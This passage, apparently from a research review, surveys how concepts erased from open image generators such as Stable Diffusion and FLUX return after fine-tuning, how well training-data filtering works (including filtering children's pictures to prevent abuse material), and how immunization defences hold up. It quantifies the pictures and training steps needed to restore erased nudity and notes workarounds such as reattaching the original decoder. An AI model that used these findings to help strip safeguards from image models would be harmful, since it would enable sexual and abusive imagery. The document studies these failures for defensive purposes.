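### Cartoon datasets and other ordinary training

Celebrities and golf equipment are fairly close to what the developers erased. Kim and colleagues used less closely related pictures. Two of their datasets, captioned cartoon pictures from Pokémon and Naruto, are common enough to appear in tutorials for the Diffusers software library. They deliberately made the third more borderline, using drawings from the anime site Danbooru that showed no exposed body parts but often resembled drawings that do.

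The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then retrained all the weights on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. For the original model, it was 56.5%.

| Erasure method | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| SDD | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |

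The closer the training pictures were to the erased content, the more of it returned. Pictures of Pokémon, which are mostly animals and monsters, had the smallest effect, but even they more than tripled SDD's rate.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of Pokémon pictures from 5 to 848. Larger sets brought back more unsafe content as training continued. With the smallest sets, the erasure weakened early and then stabilised. With both full retraining and an adapter, nudity returned before the model had learned the new style, as if the weights first moved back toward the original model. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' explanation that erasure leaves the weights in an unstable position.

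Kim and colleagues trained an adapter on five pictures of sneakers while it was attached to an erased model, then moved it to the original model. With this adapter, the original model produced harmful pictures 62% of the time, compared with 32% with a sneaker adapter trained without the erasure. The first adapter had apparently learned to counteract the erasure as well as to draw sneakers. Someone could share such an adapter without knowing it has this effect.

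The erasure held when ESD had changed the model's own weights and the Pokémon training used an adapter, with 9.2% of pictures unsafe before the training and 8.9% after. When both the erasure and the later training used adapters, the share rose from 3.9% to 20%. Suriyakumar and colleagues also used adapters after ESD but saw nearly all of the celebrities return. Their training pictures were much closer to the erased concept, which may explain the difference.

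Alam and colleagues compared 11 methods under more varied conditions, including captions in four languages other than English and pictures in artistic and medical styles. Their published robustness scores don't fit the formula given for them. SalUn's score would require a negative share of harmful pictures after the training. The ranking may still be useful, but the size of each score is hard to interpret.

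RECE and UCE, the method it builds on, were the most stable after full retraining on ordinary photographs. With other languages, MACE moved from seventh place to first, while ESD fell from a tie for fifth to ninth. A developer therefore can't pick the most durable method without knowing how people will train the model. Adapters did less damage than full retraining for most methods.

AdvUnlearn ranked near the bottom in all of these conditions, although it resisted Li and colleagues' deliberate restoration of Van Gogh's style better than the other methods in that test. Li and colleagues trained only a small adapter, while Alam and colleagues retrained models on thousands of pictures and looked for several kinds of harmful content. A method's performance in one of these tests is evidently a poor predictor of its performance in the other.

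In Alam and colleagues' tests, image quality and the match between pictures and prompts generally improved after the extra training. Users may see these usual signs of successful training and not notice that the erasure is failing.

### Human judgments of an edited model

Most of these results depend on automatic classifiers, but He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human annotators in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. They applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove unsafe content, then trained the model on 1,220 Naruto pictures. The annotators judged one picture for each of 50 prompts. DoRA, in the last column, is a variant of LoRA.

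| Judgment | Original | After UCE | UCE, then LoRA | UCE, then full retraining | UCE, then DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28 | 36 | 31 | 39 | 42 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Undecided | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Blacked out | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened the safety edit, since the number of unsafe pictures rose from two after UCE to 15 after LoRA, eight after full retraining and five after DoRA. But the safety checker was still running, and it blacked out seven of the UCE model's pictures. The checker gives false alarms, so the true count after UCE is somewhere between two and nine. If it is nine, only LoRA shows a loss of safety.

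On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, the checker blacked out nothing. UCE reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7. The increase is in the expected direction, but a difference of four pictures in 50 could easily be chance.

Kim and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-dev. After 2,000 training steps on Pokémon pictures that contained no signatures, the share of generated pictures with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25% for prompts that asked for one. They also saw more nudity after 1,500 steps. The model's developer had not disclosed what it had done to suppress signatures or nudity, so it is unclear whether the training reversed an erasure or changed the model in some other way.

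### A repeat of the golf-ball test

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated George and colleagues' design in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to get a baseline for a method of hardening erased models. They used the same base model and double threshold, with ten sets of 50 pictures. The table gives the results without hardening.

| Erasure method | Concept | Recognised before training | Pictures used before revival |
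|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Golf ball | about 5% | 50 |
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | about 5% | 300 |
| ESD-x | Golf ball | about 5% | 200 |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh | about 5% | none after 500 |
| UCE | Golf ball | 80% | erasure had failed |
| UCE | Van Gogh | 11% | none after 500 |
| Receler | Golf ball | about 5% | none after 500 |
| Receler | Van Gogh | 0% | none after 500 |

The repeat experiment confirms that ESD-u is fragile and Receler is fairly durable. With ESD-u, the erased golf ball concept returned after the first set of pictures and peaked at 75%. In the earlier study, the concept took four sets to return and reached 54%, so the number of pictures needed to restore it is only approximate.

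The two studies got nearly opposite results for UCE. George and colleagues found that it erased golf balls well (1% remained) and Van Gogh's style poorly (31% remained), while Aladawi and colleagues found that 80% and 11% remained, respectively. They suggest that UCE is sensitive to its settings and to how the software represents the prompt. The choice of substitute may also matter, and George and colleagues had mapped the golf ball to "outdoor activity". A single result for UCE may therefore reflect the settings used as much as the method.

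Aladawi and colleagues propose that a style returns more slowly than an object because it is spread across more of the network. This explanation fits their results for ESD, but not George and colleagues' results for SalUn, where Van Gogh's style returned after one set of pictures and the golf ball after three.

Their explanation for the difference between the two versions of ESD has more support. ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention, and ordinary training can reverse those changes directly. ESD-x breaks the link between the prompt and the picture, which training on unrelated pictures does less to repair. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erasing through the cross-attention layers did the most to limit the return of concepts erased with ESD.

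### Why UCE resists this training but not deliberate restoration

Unrelated training hardly brings back celebrities erased with UCE, yet Li and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style to a UCE-edited model within 100 steps by training on imitations of it. This is probably because UCE changes how the model responds to particular words. Pictures of other people have captions with other names, so training on them should do little to change the response to an erased name. Training on pictures captioned with the erased name directly retrains the response that UCE changed. ESD instead changes many weights that other concepts also use, so training on those concepts can undo its changes.

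The results of He and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since their LoRA training used only Naruto pictures and still weakened UCE's edit. But they attached the adapter to the text encoder, while Suriyakumar and colleagues trained the denoising network. UCE's edit is fitted to the vectors that the original text encoder produces. If training changes those vectors, the edit may no longer match them, even though the edited weights haven't changed. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

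UCE also erases names better than broad categories. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), it reduced the share of pictures with sexual or violent content only from 65% to 60%, while ESD reduced it to 34% and Receler to 27%. Unsafe content has no single name for UCE to redirect. UCE's stability in this category mostly reflects how little it removed, so a user who wants such pictures may not need to fine-tune the model.

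## Experiments on models trained without the unwanted images

A developer who removes pictures of a concept from the training data doesn't need to erase the concept afterwards. The restorations described so far worked on models that had learned to draw the concept before it was erased, and often still could. A model trained without those pictures should never have learned the concept, so an attacker would have to train it from scratch on that concept, which ought to take more pictures and more training than reversing an erasure.

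### Teaching a model something it has never seen

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested this with paintings. They trained a model with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the roughly 9 million photographs left after they discarded any whose captions or content suggested art. Its text encoder had learned only from text, so it added no knowledge of what paintings look like. One researcher checked 10,000 of these photographs and found no paintings, though 71 contained other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations.

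Textual inversion had restored many erased concepts. Given Van Gogh's paintings as examples, it reproduced his style with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not with the photograph-only model. The comparison covers only one painter, but it agrees with Pham and colleagues' results for unfamiliar film characters.

Ren and colleagues did succeed with LoRA adapters, training one for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings. In a user study, 76% of participants thought the adapter's pictures matched the artist's style better than those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the artist's name. An adapter trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 did about equally well, although Ren and colleagues estimate that a third of that model's training pictures contained art. Filtering therefore blocked the method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the method that changes them still worked with a few dozen pictures.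 Styles may be easier to restore than other concepts, because photographs also contain the colours and shapes that make them up.

### Combining things learned separately

Filtering can also fail because a model can draw combinations it has never seen. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) demonstrated this with simple synthetic pictures. Success at a combination depended on the product of the model's abilities at each part, so it appeared suddenly during training. In a hypothetical example, a model that gets each of two features right 30% of the time gets both right 9% of the time, rising to 81% when it gets each right 90% of the time.

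Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) found the same with photographs of faces in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) They trained small models on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and varying numbers of pictures of people with glasses and other hair colours. With 750 pictures of glasses, about 0.1% of the results showed a blond person wearing them, and with 1,000, 1.5% did. A second test used black hair and guided the model toward one feature and then the other. In that test, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for the combination to appear 9% of the time. By the formula given earlier, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 2,995 tries at 0.1%, 199 at 1.5% and 32 at 9%.

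If a developer deletes only the pictures that show a harmful combination, the model can still produce it by combining harmless concepts it learned from other pictures. For this reason, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

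### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI applied similar reasoning to Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote that "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, so the company removed the NSFW ("not safe for work") content, here meaning sexual content. Mostaque told critics that users could fine-tune it back in, and that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

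Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* explains that the developers used a classifier to score pictures for explicit content. They set the cut-off at 0.1, which they considered conservative, and trained the model from scratch on the remaining pictures. For version 2.1, Stability AI trained the models further with a looser cut-off of 0.98, which excludes only pictures that the classifier scores as almost certainly explicit.

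Creţu and colleagues note that two later studies still got sexually explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.x. They don't separate the two versions, so the looser filter may explain some of those pictures. The strict filter could also have missed some explicit training pictures, since classifiers make mistakes, and a model can build on what it learned from borderline ones. The company didn't release a matching model trained on unfiltered data, so it's unclear from the released models how much difference the filter made.

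### How many pictures a filter misses

Creţu and colleagues ran that comparison in a study that appeared in December 2025 and was accepted to the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They filtered out images of children instead of sexual content, partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define, while a child is anyone under 18.

They first compared more than 20 ways to find children in captioned pictures, including word lists, age estimators and models that answer questions about an image. The tests used 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from the CC3M dataset and 2,000 from the LAION-Face dataset. Only about a tenth of the CC3M pictures of children had the word "child" or "children" in the caption, and the best caption-based method found 59% of them. The best method that used only the picture found 88%, and the best combination of the two found 94%.

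That combination also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children. Creţu and colleagues estimate that it left about 9,800 pictures of children among CC3M's 2.3 million. The most effective method was too expensive to run on all of LAION-Face, so they used the one they had chosen for CC3M. It found 87% of the children in LAION-Face and left about 519,000 pictures of children among 34 million.

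### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers then trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each dataset, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. As is standard, they trained only the denoising network and used ready-made versions of the other parts. They then prompted the models for a child wearing glasses, their harmless stand-in. The filter had removed most images of children but had not targeted glasses, just as a real filter for children would leave adult nudity in the dataset.

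More than 1,100 recruited raters judged the pictures, with about five ratings for each. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. The table gives the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, and how much older the children looked than those from the unfiltered model, after adjustment for picture quality and style. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for CC3M and the second for LAION-Face.

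| Use of the filtered model | Tries needed | Years older |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written from general knowledge | 12 and 9 | 7.9 and 7.3 |
| Prompts found by an automated search | 9 and 7 | 6.5 and 6.6 |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children | one more than the unfiltered model, and the same number | 2.6 and 3.3 |

Twelve tries take a minute at five seconds each, so the filter added a negligible delay by this measure. But the children from the unfiltered models looked about seven and a half on average, while those from the filtered models looked about 15. Both counted as successes, so the number of tries misses much of the filter's effect. The filtered models would presumably have needed more tries under a standard that excluded teenagers.

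Fine-tuning removed most of this difference too. The researchers didn't select fine-tuning pictures of children wearing glasses, because the model could already generate glasses. They also used DreamBooth to teach the models three specific children from eight photographs each, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. That test was small, with ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the research team.

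The fine-tuning by Creţu and colleagues took 16 minutes, about as long as Polowczyk and colleagues needed to restore erased objects. The clearest extra requirement was images, since the fine-tuning used 1,000 and Polowczyk and colleagues' adapter started with six. It may not have needed that many, because Creţu and colleagues didn't report whether fewer would have been enough.

### A concept that was certainly missing

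Since the filter had missed some children, fine-tuning might only have strengthened what the model already knew. To rule this out, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that could not have been in the training data because it first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained.

The model never drew Sprigatito from its name or from 20 written descriptions, each tried five times. The researchers then trained an adapter on 200 pictures from an image search. One of them judged that 87 of 100 pictures generated afterwards showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

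The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with its letters scrambled. With only the denoising network trained, the model could now draw the character but could not consistently put glasses on it. When they also trained the text encoder, the count was 85 out of 100.

This shows that filtering can't stop a model from learning something new, but it isn't a good measure of how much it would take to teach a model a whole missing category. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on plenty of cats and cartoons, so Sprigatito was a variation on what it had already learned, much like a new dog in DreamBooth. The photograph-only model is a better test because it was trained without any paintings, and it learned from even fewer example pictures. Neither experiment covers a category as varied as the human body.

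### What filtering costs the developer

Stability AI could filter out sexual content fairly cheaply because the dataset came with scores for explicitness. Finding images of children is much more expensive. Checking LAION-Face with the most effective method would have cost about $23,400 and taken more than 32 years if the pictures were processed one at a time. The cheaper method took nine days on eight A100 GPUs. For a dataset of 2 billion pictures, Creţu and colleagues estimate that processing one picture at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. More GPUs would shorten this but increase the cost.

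The developer also loses useful pictures. The filter removed 27% of CC3M, but only about 7% of that dataset shows children, so roughly three-quarters of the removed pictures had no child in them.

These losses can affect related concepts. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because nearly every playground in a dataset of faces has a child in it. On CC3M, where many pictures contain no people, the filtered model was not significantly worse at them. Women drawn for the prompt "mother" looked about 9 to 12 years older than without filtering, and on LAION-Face they more often came out as paintings or dolls. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems, but on CC3M it made the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

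General quality scores mostly did not reflect any of this. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of unsafe pictures and found that filtering had no measurable effect on quality, but they used similar overall scores, which can miss damage to a single concept. They also removed only 1.2% of their data, so filtering could do much less damage.

### How far the results reach

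The models in Creţu and colleagues' study are small. Each took five days to train on four GPUs, under half a percent of the GPU time usually cited for Stable Diffusion. The researchers expect filtering to work even less well on billions of pictures, because a larger dataset leaves in more pictures of children that the filter missed and produces a more capable model. Their model trained on the larger dataset did need fewer tries, but the filter also missed a larger share of the children in that dataset, and the pictures were different, so size may not be the reason.

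In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the share of unsafe pictures in the training data affected the output, but the absolute number did not. Models trained on 1 million and 8 million pictures, each with 1.2% unsafe, produced unsafe pictures at about the same rate. If this also holds for pictures of children, a billion-picture dataset would not be worse than a smaller one with the same filter merely because it contains more pictures that the filter missed. It could still be worse because a model trained on it is better at combining concepts.

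Using glasses as a stand-in is a more serious limit, because glasses are a small addition to a face and the material that the filter is meant to prevent is more complex. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to produce one may differ from its ability to produce the other. They also tested only one architecture, with a ready-made text encoder that had presumably learned about children from its own training data.

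Their conclusion that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection" is a little too strong. Filtering changed what people got from prompts alone, and someone had to fine-tune the model to undo most of that change. The evidence does support their conclusion when someone is willing to fine-tune the model.

### The case for filtering anyway

Friedrich and colleagues still recommend filtering as one safeguard among several. They experimented on a newer kind of model, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained mostly on synthetic images. They tested each version with the mostly provocative prompts from their survey of released models. Their definition of "unsafe" was broad and included weapons and disasters as well as nudity.

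| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing the last unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of the training data, cut unsafe output by a fifth. Nudity and sexual content changed most with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm hardly changed, perhaps because they depend more on context than on any particular thing in the picture. Tripling the model's size made little difference.

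The first row shows the limits of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter version of the filtered model by discarding every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, and 13.6% of the images it generated were still unsafe. They attribute this mainly to the model's ability to combine safe parts into unsafe images. Replacing the ordinary filtered model's text encoder with one trained for safety lowered its share of unsafe images to 9.6%, but, as with AdvUnlearn, a separate encoder protects an open model only while the user keeps it.

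Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the filter's effect. After training on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, the fully filtered model produced unsafe pictures 25.3% of the time, more than the model with 1.2% unsafe data had before fine-tuning. The same training raised the other models' rates too, so the filtered model still produced fewer unsafe pictures than they did, but the gap between it and the model with the most unsafe training data shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes models generally more capable and realistic, which also makes their unsafe pictures easier to recognise.

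For open models, the paper also relies on the familiar argument that users can't remove a choice of training data. (The first author works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing.) With harmless prompts, all of the models produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so filtering the training data had no measurable benefit for people who weren't looking for such content. It helps against people who seek such content through prompts but don't know how to retrain a model, or don't bother.

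Kale and colleagues also cautiously favour partial cleaning. They write that it "may be effective, though the bar is high", since 64 pictures of a supposedly removed feature were enough for a model to learn it in their experiment. They leave open whether removing, say, 99.9% of the material could prevent this.

### What researchers may not test

The law is one reason the problem is still open. In a position paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Kale and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn argue that AI safety research usually assumes people can inspect the harmful data and test whether a model produces it. With child sexual abuse material, people generally can't do either.

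In the United States, according to the paper, AI developers may compare files with digital fingerprints of known material, but with narrow exceptions they may not view it or train on it. Reporting hotlines can hold it and use it to train detectors. Only law enforcement may generate it, and police forces may lack the money or expertise to evaluate image models. A developer who prompts a model for such pictures to check that it refuses therefore breaks the law if the model produces one. Developers report either testing harmless stand-ins or avoiding the subject.

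Kale and colleagues call these restrictions ethical and necessary, and propose a secure way for approved institutions to run the tests, which they acknowledge would need strict rules against leaks and misuse. They also discuss the objection that child safety needs better use of existing methods, not new ones. They answer that the technical problems are familiar, but the legal limits rule out some of the usual solutions, such as defences that have to train on examples of what they block.

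Published documentation doesn't supply the missing information. In the paper's review of public documentation for 14 image and video generators, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. FLUX.1 had none, although Black Forest Labs later published test results for FLUX.2. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a developer has no safeguards. The paper's legal analysis mainly concerns the United States.

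Because of these limits, evidence on filtering will probably continue to come from tests on stand-in concepts. If a filter fails to prevent a model from generating something as simple as a child wearing glasses, there is good reason to doubt that it works for other concepts. A filter that passed such a test would still need to be checked directly, which its developer cannot lawfully do.

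## Tests of methods meant to make restoration expensive

Erasure and data filtering do little to stop someone who is willing to fine-tune a model. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail or take longer by training the model in advance to resist it, a method called immunization. In the cost formula, immunization aims to raise t₁, the time it takes to adapt the model, whereas erasure mainly lowers the success rate of each try.

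A developer could make an erased concept hard to restore by releasing a model that can't learn anything new, but many people download open models to fine-tune them. An immunized model should therefore resist training on the unwanted concept but still learn harmless subjects, such as a user's dog, at the usual speed. Doing both is difficult because the two kinds of training use the same loss and often change the same layers.

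### Simulating the attack in advance

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced immunization for image generators. Their method has two levels:

choose θ to maximise L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will release, φ is the weights that an attacker's fine-tuning changes (those of an adapter, for example), and L is the usual training loss on pictures of the unwanted concept. At the inner level, a simulated attacker adjusts φ to minimize L. At the outer level, the developer looks for a θ that keeps L high even after the attacker's best attempt.

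Simulating the attacker's full training before each update would take far too long, so Zheng and Yeh simulate one training step, adjust the cross-attention layers to make the attacker's result worse, and repeat. They also tried raising the loss without simulating an attacker, but the model then produced poor images even after fine-tuning on a different subject.

In the main test, ESD had erased one of ten objects from each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a LoRA adapter was trained on 20 pictures of the missing object. After three training passes through the pictures, a classifier recognised the object in 45.5% of generated images without immunization and 2.2% with it. Immunizing a model took six minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on one data-centre GPU, about as much as training the adapter.

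Zheng and Yeh's recognition rates come from very short attacks of three passes through 20 pictures. They also ran attacks of 20 passes, and the immunized models' pictures still looked less like the reference pictures.

The protection was weaker in other tests. With an adapter trained on 50 explicit pictures, a model without immunization produced about 40% as much detectable nudity as the original model, and immunization only halved that amount. Zheng and Yeh also immunized ordinary models against learning particular new subjects. This lowered a standard likeness score by an average of 37% when the attacker used textual inversion, but only 12% when the attacker used DreamBooth, which can change far more of the model.

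Immunization also damaged concepts it was not meant to affect. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 64% to 26% in the model immunized against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. They mostly immunized models against one concept at a time. They also ran a preliminary test with three, and warn that this may do more damage to other concepts.

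### Making related concepts collapse

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, suggest that erased concepts return easily partly because the model still knows related harmless ones. A model that can draw skin has less to learn about nudity. Their method sets a trap, so that fine-tuning on the erased concept ruins the related knowledge. It adds the following loss to an ordinary erasure method:

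L_meta = −L(θ′; F) − ζ [L(θ′; R) − L(θ; R)],  with θ′ = θ − τ ∇L(θ; F)

F is a set of pictures of the erased concept, and R is a set of harmless pictures. A simulated attacker gets the weights θ′ after a training step of size τ, and ζ sets the strength of the trap. Minimizing L_meta should make the attacked model bad at the erased concept (the first term) and worse than before at harmless ones (the bracket).

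For a small step, this is approximately

L_meta ≈ −L(θ; F) + τ ‖g_F‖² + τζ (g_F · g_R)

where g_F and g_R are the gradients of the loss on the two sets of pictures. The second term shrinks the gradient that the attacker follows, which slows relearning. The third makes the two gradients point in opposing directions.

In an invented example with two weights, the gradient for nudity is (1, 0) and the gradient for women is (0.6, 0.8). A training step of size 0.1 on nudity lowers the loss for nudity by about 0.1 and the loss for women by about 0.06, so learning one helps with the other. If meta-unlearning changes the gradient for women to (−0.6, 0.8), the same step raises the loss for women by about 0.06.

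Neither effect has to last. An attacker can compensate for a small gradient by taking larger steps, and the formula applies only near the released weights. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one protected model on explicit pictures, its picture for the word "woman" had no human features after the first step. Continuing for another 11 steps partly repaired the damage, and the model began to draw women again, though not well.

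They tested the method with six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using explicit pictures made with another generator. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found nudity, which was 97% for the original model. ESD-f retrains the whole denoising network, and η is the strength of the erasure.

| Erasure method | 50 steps, no defence | 50 steps, with defence | 300 steps, no defence | 300 steps, with defence |
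|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 23 | 4 | 54 | 38 |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 23 | 8 | 36 | 26 |
| ESD-f, η = 3 | 48 | 6 | 60 | 36 |
| SDD | 43 | 15 | 54 | 35 |
| UCE | 28 | 18 | 58 | 43 |
| RECE | 11 | 6 | 23 | 15 |

The defence worked well for the first 50 steps and much less well by step 300, the end of the longest attack in the study. The protected UCE model's rate doubled between steps 200 and 300, so the rate had probably not peaked.

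The first model in the table recovered about as much in 300 steps with the defence as in 100 to 200 steps without it. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs took about half a second per step on a home graphics card. At that speed, the defence would add less than two minutes to the attack. By the cost formula, the attacker would also need seven tries instead of four for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would add another 15 seconds.

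The defence did little harm to ordinary pictures. On the usual scale, where lower is better, the worst-affected of the six models went from 17.6 to 19.2, and two models improved. Gao and colleagues also protected SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, against the return of nudity, two cartoon characters and two painters' styles. The evidence for SDXL consists of sample pictures made after 100 steps of fine-tuning, a third as many as in the longest attack on the smaller model.

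### Protecting what the model should keep

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, looked for a defence that does less damage than IMMA. Their method alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the model trains normally on harmless pictures. In the other, it minimises

L_immunize = L_max + β L_noise

L_max is the usual loss on the unwanted concept with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at that concept. This may spoil only the final output and leave useful information in the network's intermediate layers. L_noise therefore makes the activity in those layers resemble random noise whenever the model processes the concept. Abdalla and colleagues borrowed this technique from work on language models. β balances the two terms. Unlike IMMA, GIFT doesn't simulate an attack, so the developer doesn't have to choose which fine-tuning method to prepare for.

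The researchers immunized Stable Diffusion 1.5 against 26 objects, ten art styles and sexual content, one at a time, then attacked it with DreamBooth. In the Van Gogh test, the attacker trained the model on 20 generated imitations of his style. A model protected only by ESD reacquired the style within 100 steps, while GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the GIFT-protected model produced something like Van Gogh's style but mostly copied the training pictures, and a prompt for a cat in his style didn't give a proper cat. This would frustrate someone who wants new pictures, though 600 steps would take only about five minutes at Liu and Zhang's speed.

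In sample pictures, GIFT still blocked explicit content after 2,500 steps of training on 20 pictures. A LoRA adapter also failed to restore an erased concept in one test. Most of the other evidence is similarity scores on graphs, which don't translate into a recovery rate. On objects, GIFT's scores generally fell between those of IMMA and an unprotected model, and Abdalla and colleagues describe GIFT as less aggressive than IMMA. Immunizing a model against an object took 1,000 steps on one data-centre GPU and 500 generated pictures of harmless things.

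The study is also an independent test of IMMA. The protection was strong, since fine-tuning an IMMA-protected model on the Van Gogh imitations produced only noise. But the model had also become much worse at learning harmless subjects, an ability Zheng and Yeh had reported it kept. With sexual content, the combination of ESD and IMMA failed to stop explicit pictures from returning and also impaired the learning of harmless subjects. This is worrying because Zheng and Yeh had recommended IMMA for models with erased concepts, although the result rests on a small number of sample pictures.

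Pan, Gao and colleagues based an earlier method on neural networks' tendency to lose old abilities when they learn new ones (*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*). Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) re-tested it in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* and found that it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than ordinary erasure and made harmless pictures noticeably worse.

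Their own method, ResAlign, includes the effect of later fine-tuning in the erasure itself. It minimises

H(θ) + α K(θ) + β [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

H measures how well the model draws harmful pictures, K how far its harmless outputs have moved from the original's, and θ_FT is the set of weights after fine-tuning. The bracket is the amount of harmful ability that fine-tuning brings back. To calculate its effect exactly, the developer would have to store every step of a simulated fine-tuning run, which takes too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues use an approximation:

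θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

L_FT is the fine-tuning loss, the second term penalises large changes from the starting weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method repeats this with many simulated datasets and kinds of fine-tuning, so that the protection doesn't depend on any single dataset or kind of fine-tuning.

The approximation is reasonable when someone briefly trains a model on a cartoon style, the main case ResAlign addresses. It is less suitable when someone wants the erased content back, because they can keep training until the weights have moved far. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign preserved safety better than earlier methods across many kinds of fine-tuning, and that it remained effective when the training data included some harmful pictures or the attacker adapted to the defence.

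### Protecting the decoder as well

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) defend two parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *PATRONUS*. They train the image decoder to produce a blank picture when the latent represents something unsafe, which builds the safety check into a part that the model can't work without. They also train the denoising network to estimate zero noise for unsafe pictures, so that it doesn't form them properly. They then strengthen both parts against simulated attackers who vary their training methods.

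This takes much more training than IMMA's single simulated step. Each part goes through 1,500 rounds of 20 attack steps, for 60,000 simulated steps in total. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly suffered, with a score of 23.6 compared with 23.4 for the original model. Without fine-tuning, prompts from three collections designed to get around safeguards succeeded 1 to 3% of the time, compared with 40 to 85% on the original model.

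In the main fine-tuning test, the researchers trained the denoising network on 200 captioned explicit pictures. The average CLIP score stayed near 17.5, not far above the score of a black rectangle. With ESD, it rose to 32.5 after a single step. That is surprisingly fast, and a harmless picture can score high if it fits the rest of the prompt, so this comparison doesn't give a recovery rate either.

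Patronus is unusual because its developers looked for the point where it fails. They found that it resisted attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 training steps, but occasionally produced unsafe pictures when attackers had more of either. They compare this with 200 pictures and 20 steps for earlier defences, and conclude that Patronus multiplies the data an attacker needs by 10 and the computation by 25.

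These multiples start from a very small base. They also seem to compare different attacks, because the paper's description suggests that the 2,000-picture test retrained the decoder, while the tests of earlier defences retrained the denoising network. An attacker may not need to retrain the decoder. The original decoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public and works with the protected denoising network, so a user can put it back, as with AdvUnlearn's text encoder. Only a developer who had never released the original decoder would avoid this problem.

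Li, Pang and colleagues tested the denoising network with the original decoder in place, which is close to what such a user would face. They trained it on 3,000 captioned explicit pictures, using several optimizers (rules for turning gradients into changes in the weights). Some optimizers made no progress, but the two best brought the loss close to the original model's. The researchers count the small remaining gap as a success. With LoRA adapters, the loss stayed above 1. A network that always estimates zero noise has a loss of about 1, so the adapters had apparently learned nothing useful.

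The published table for the matching test of the decoder stops after 50 steps. By then, the best optimizer had reduced the loss from 0.41 to 0.019, compared with about 0.003 for the original decoder. Li, Pang and colleagues conclude that the attack failed, but the loss was still falling at that point and had dropped by two-fifths in the last ten steps.

### Restricting the direction of training

Aladawi and colleagues add a short hardening stage to a model after erasure. The developer first chooses harmless concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls for a golf ball. The method runs the model on these and records what enters each layer. It then finds the main directions in which those inputs vary and builds a matrix, P, that picks out the part of any gradient lying along them. Finally, it continues the erasure training for 100 steps, but removes that part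 from every update:

g ← g − gP

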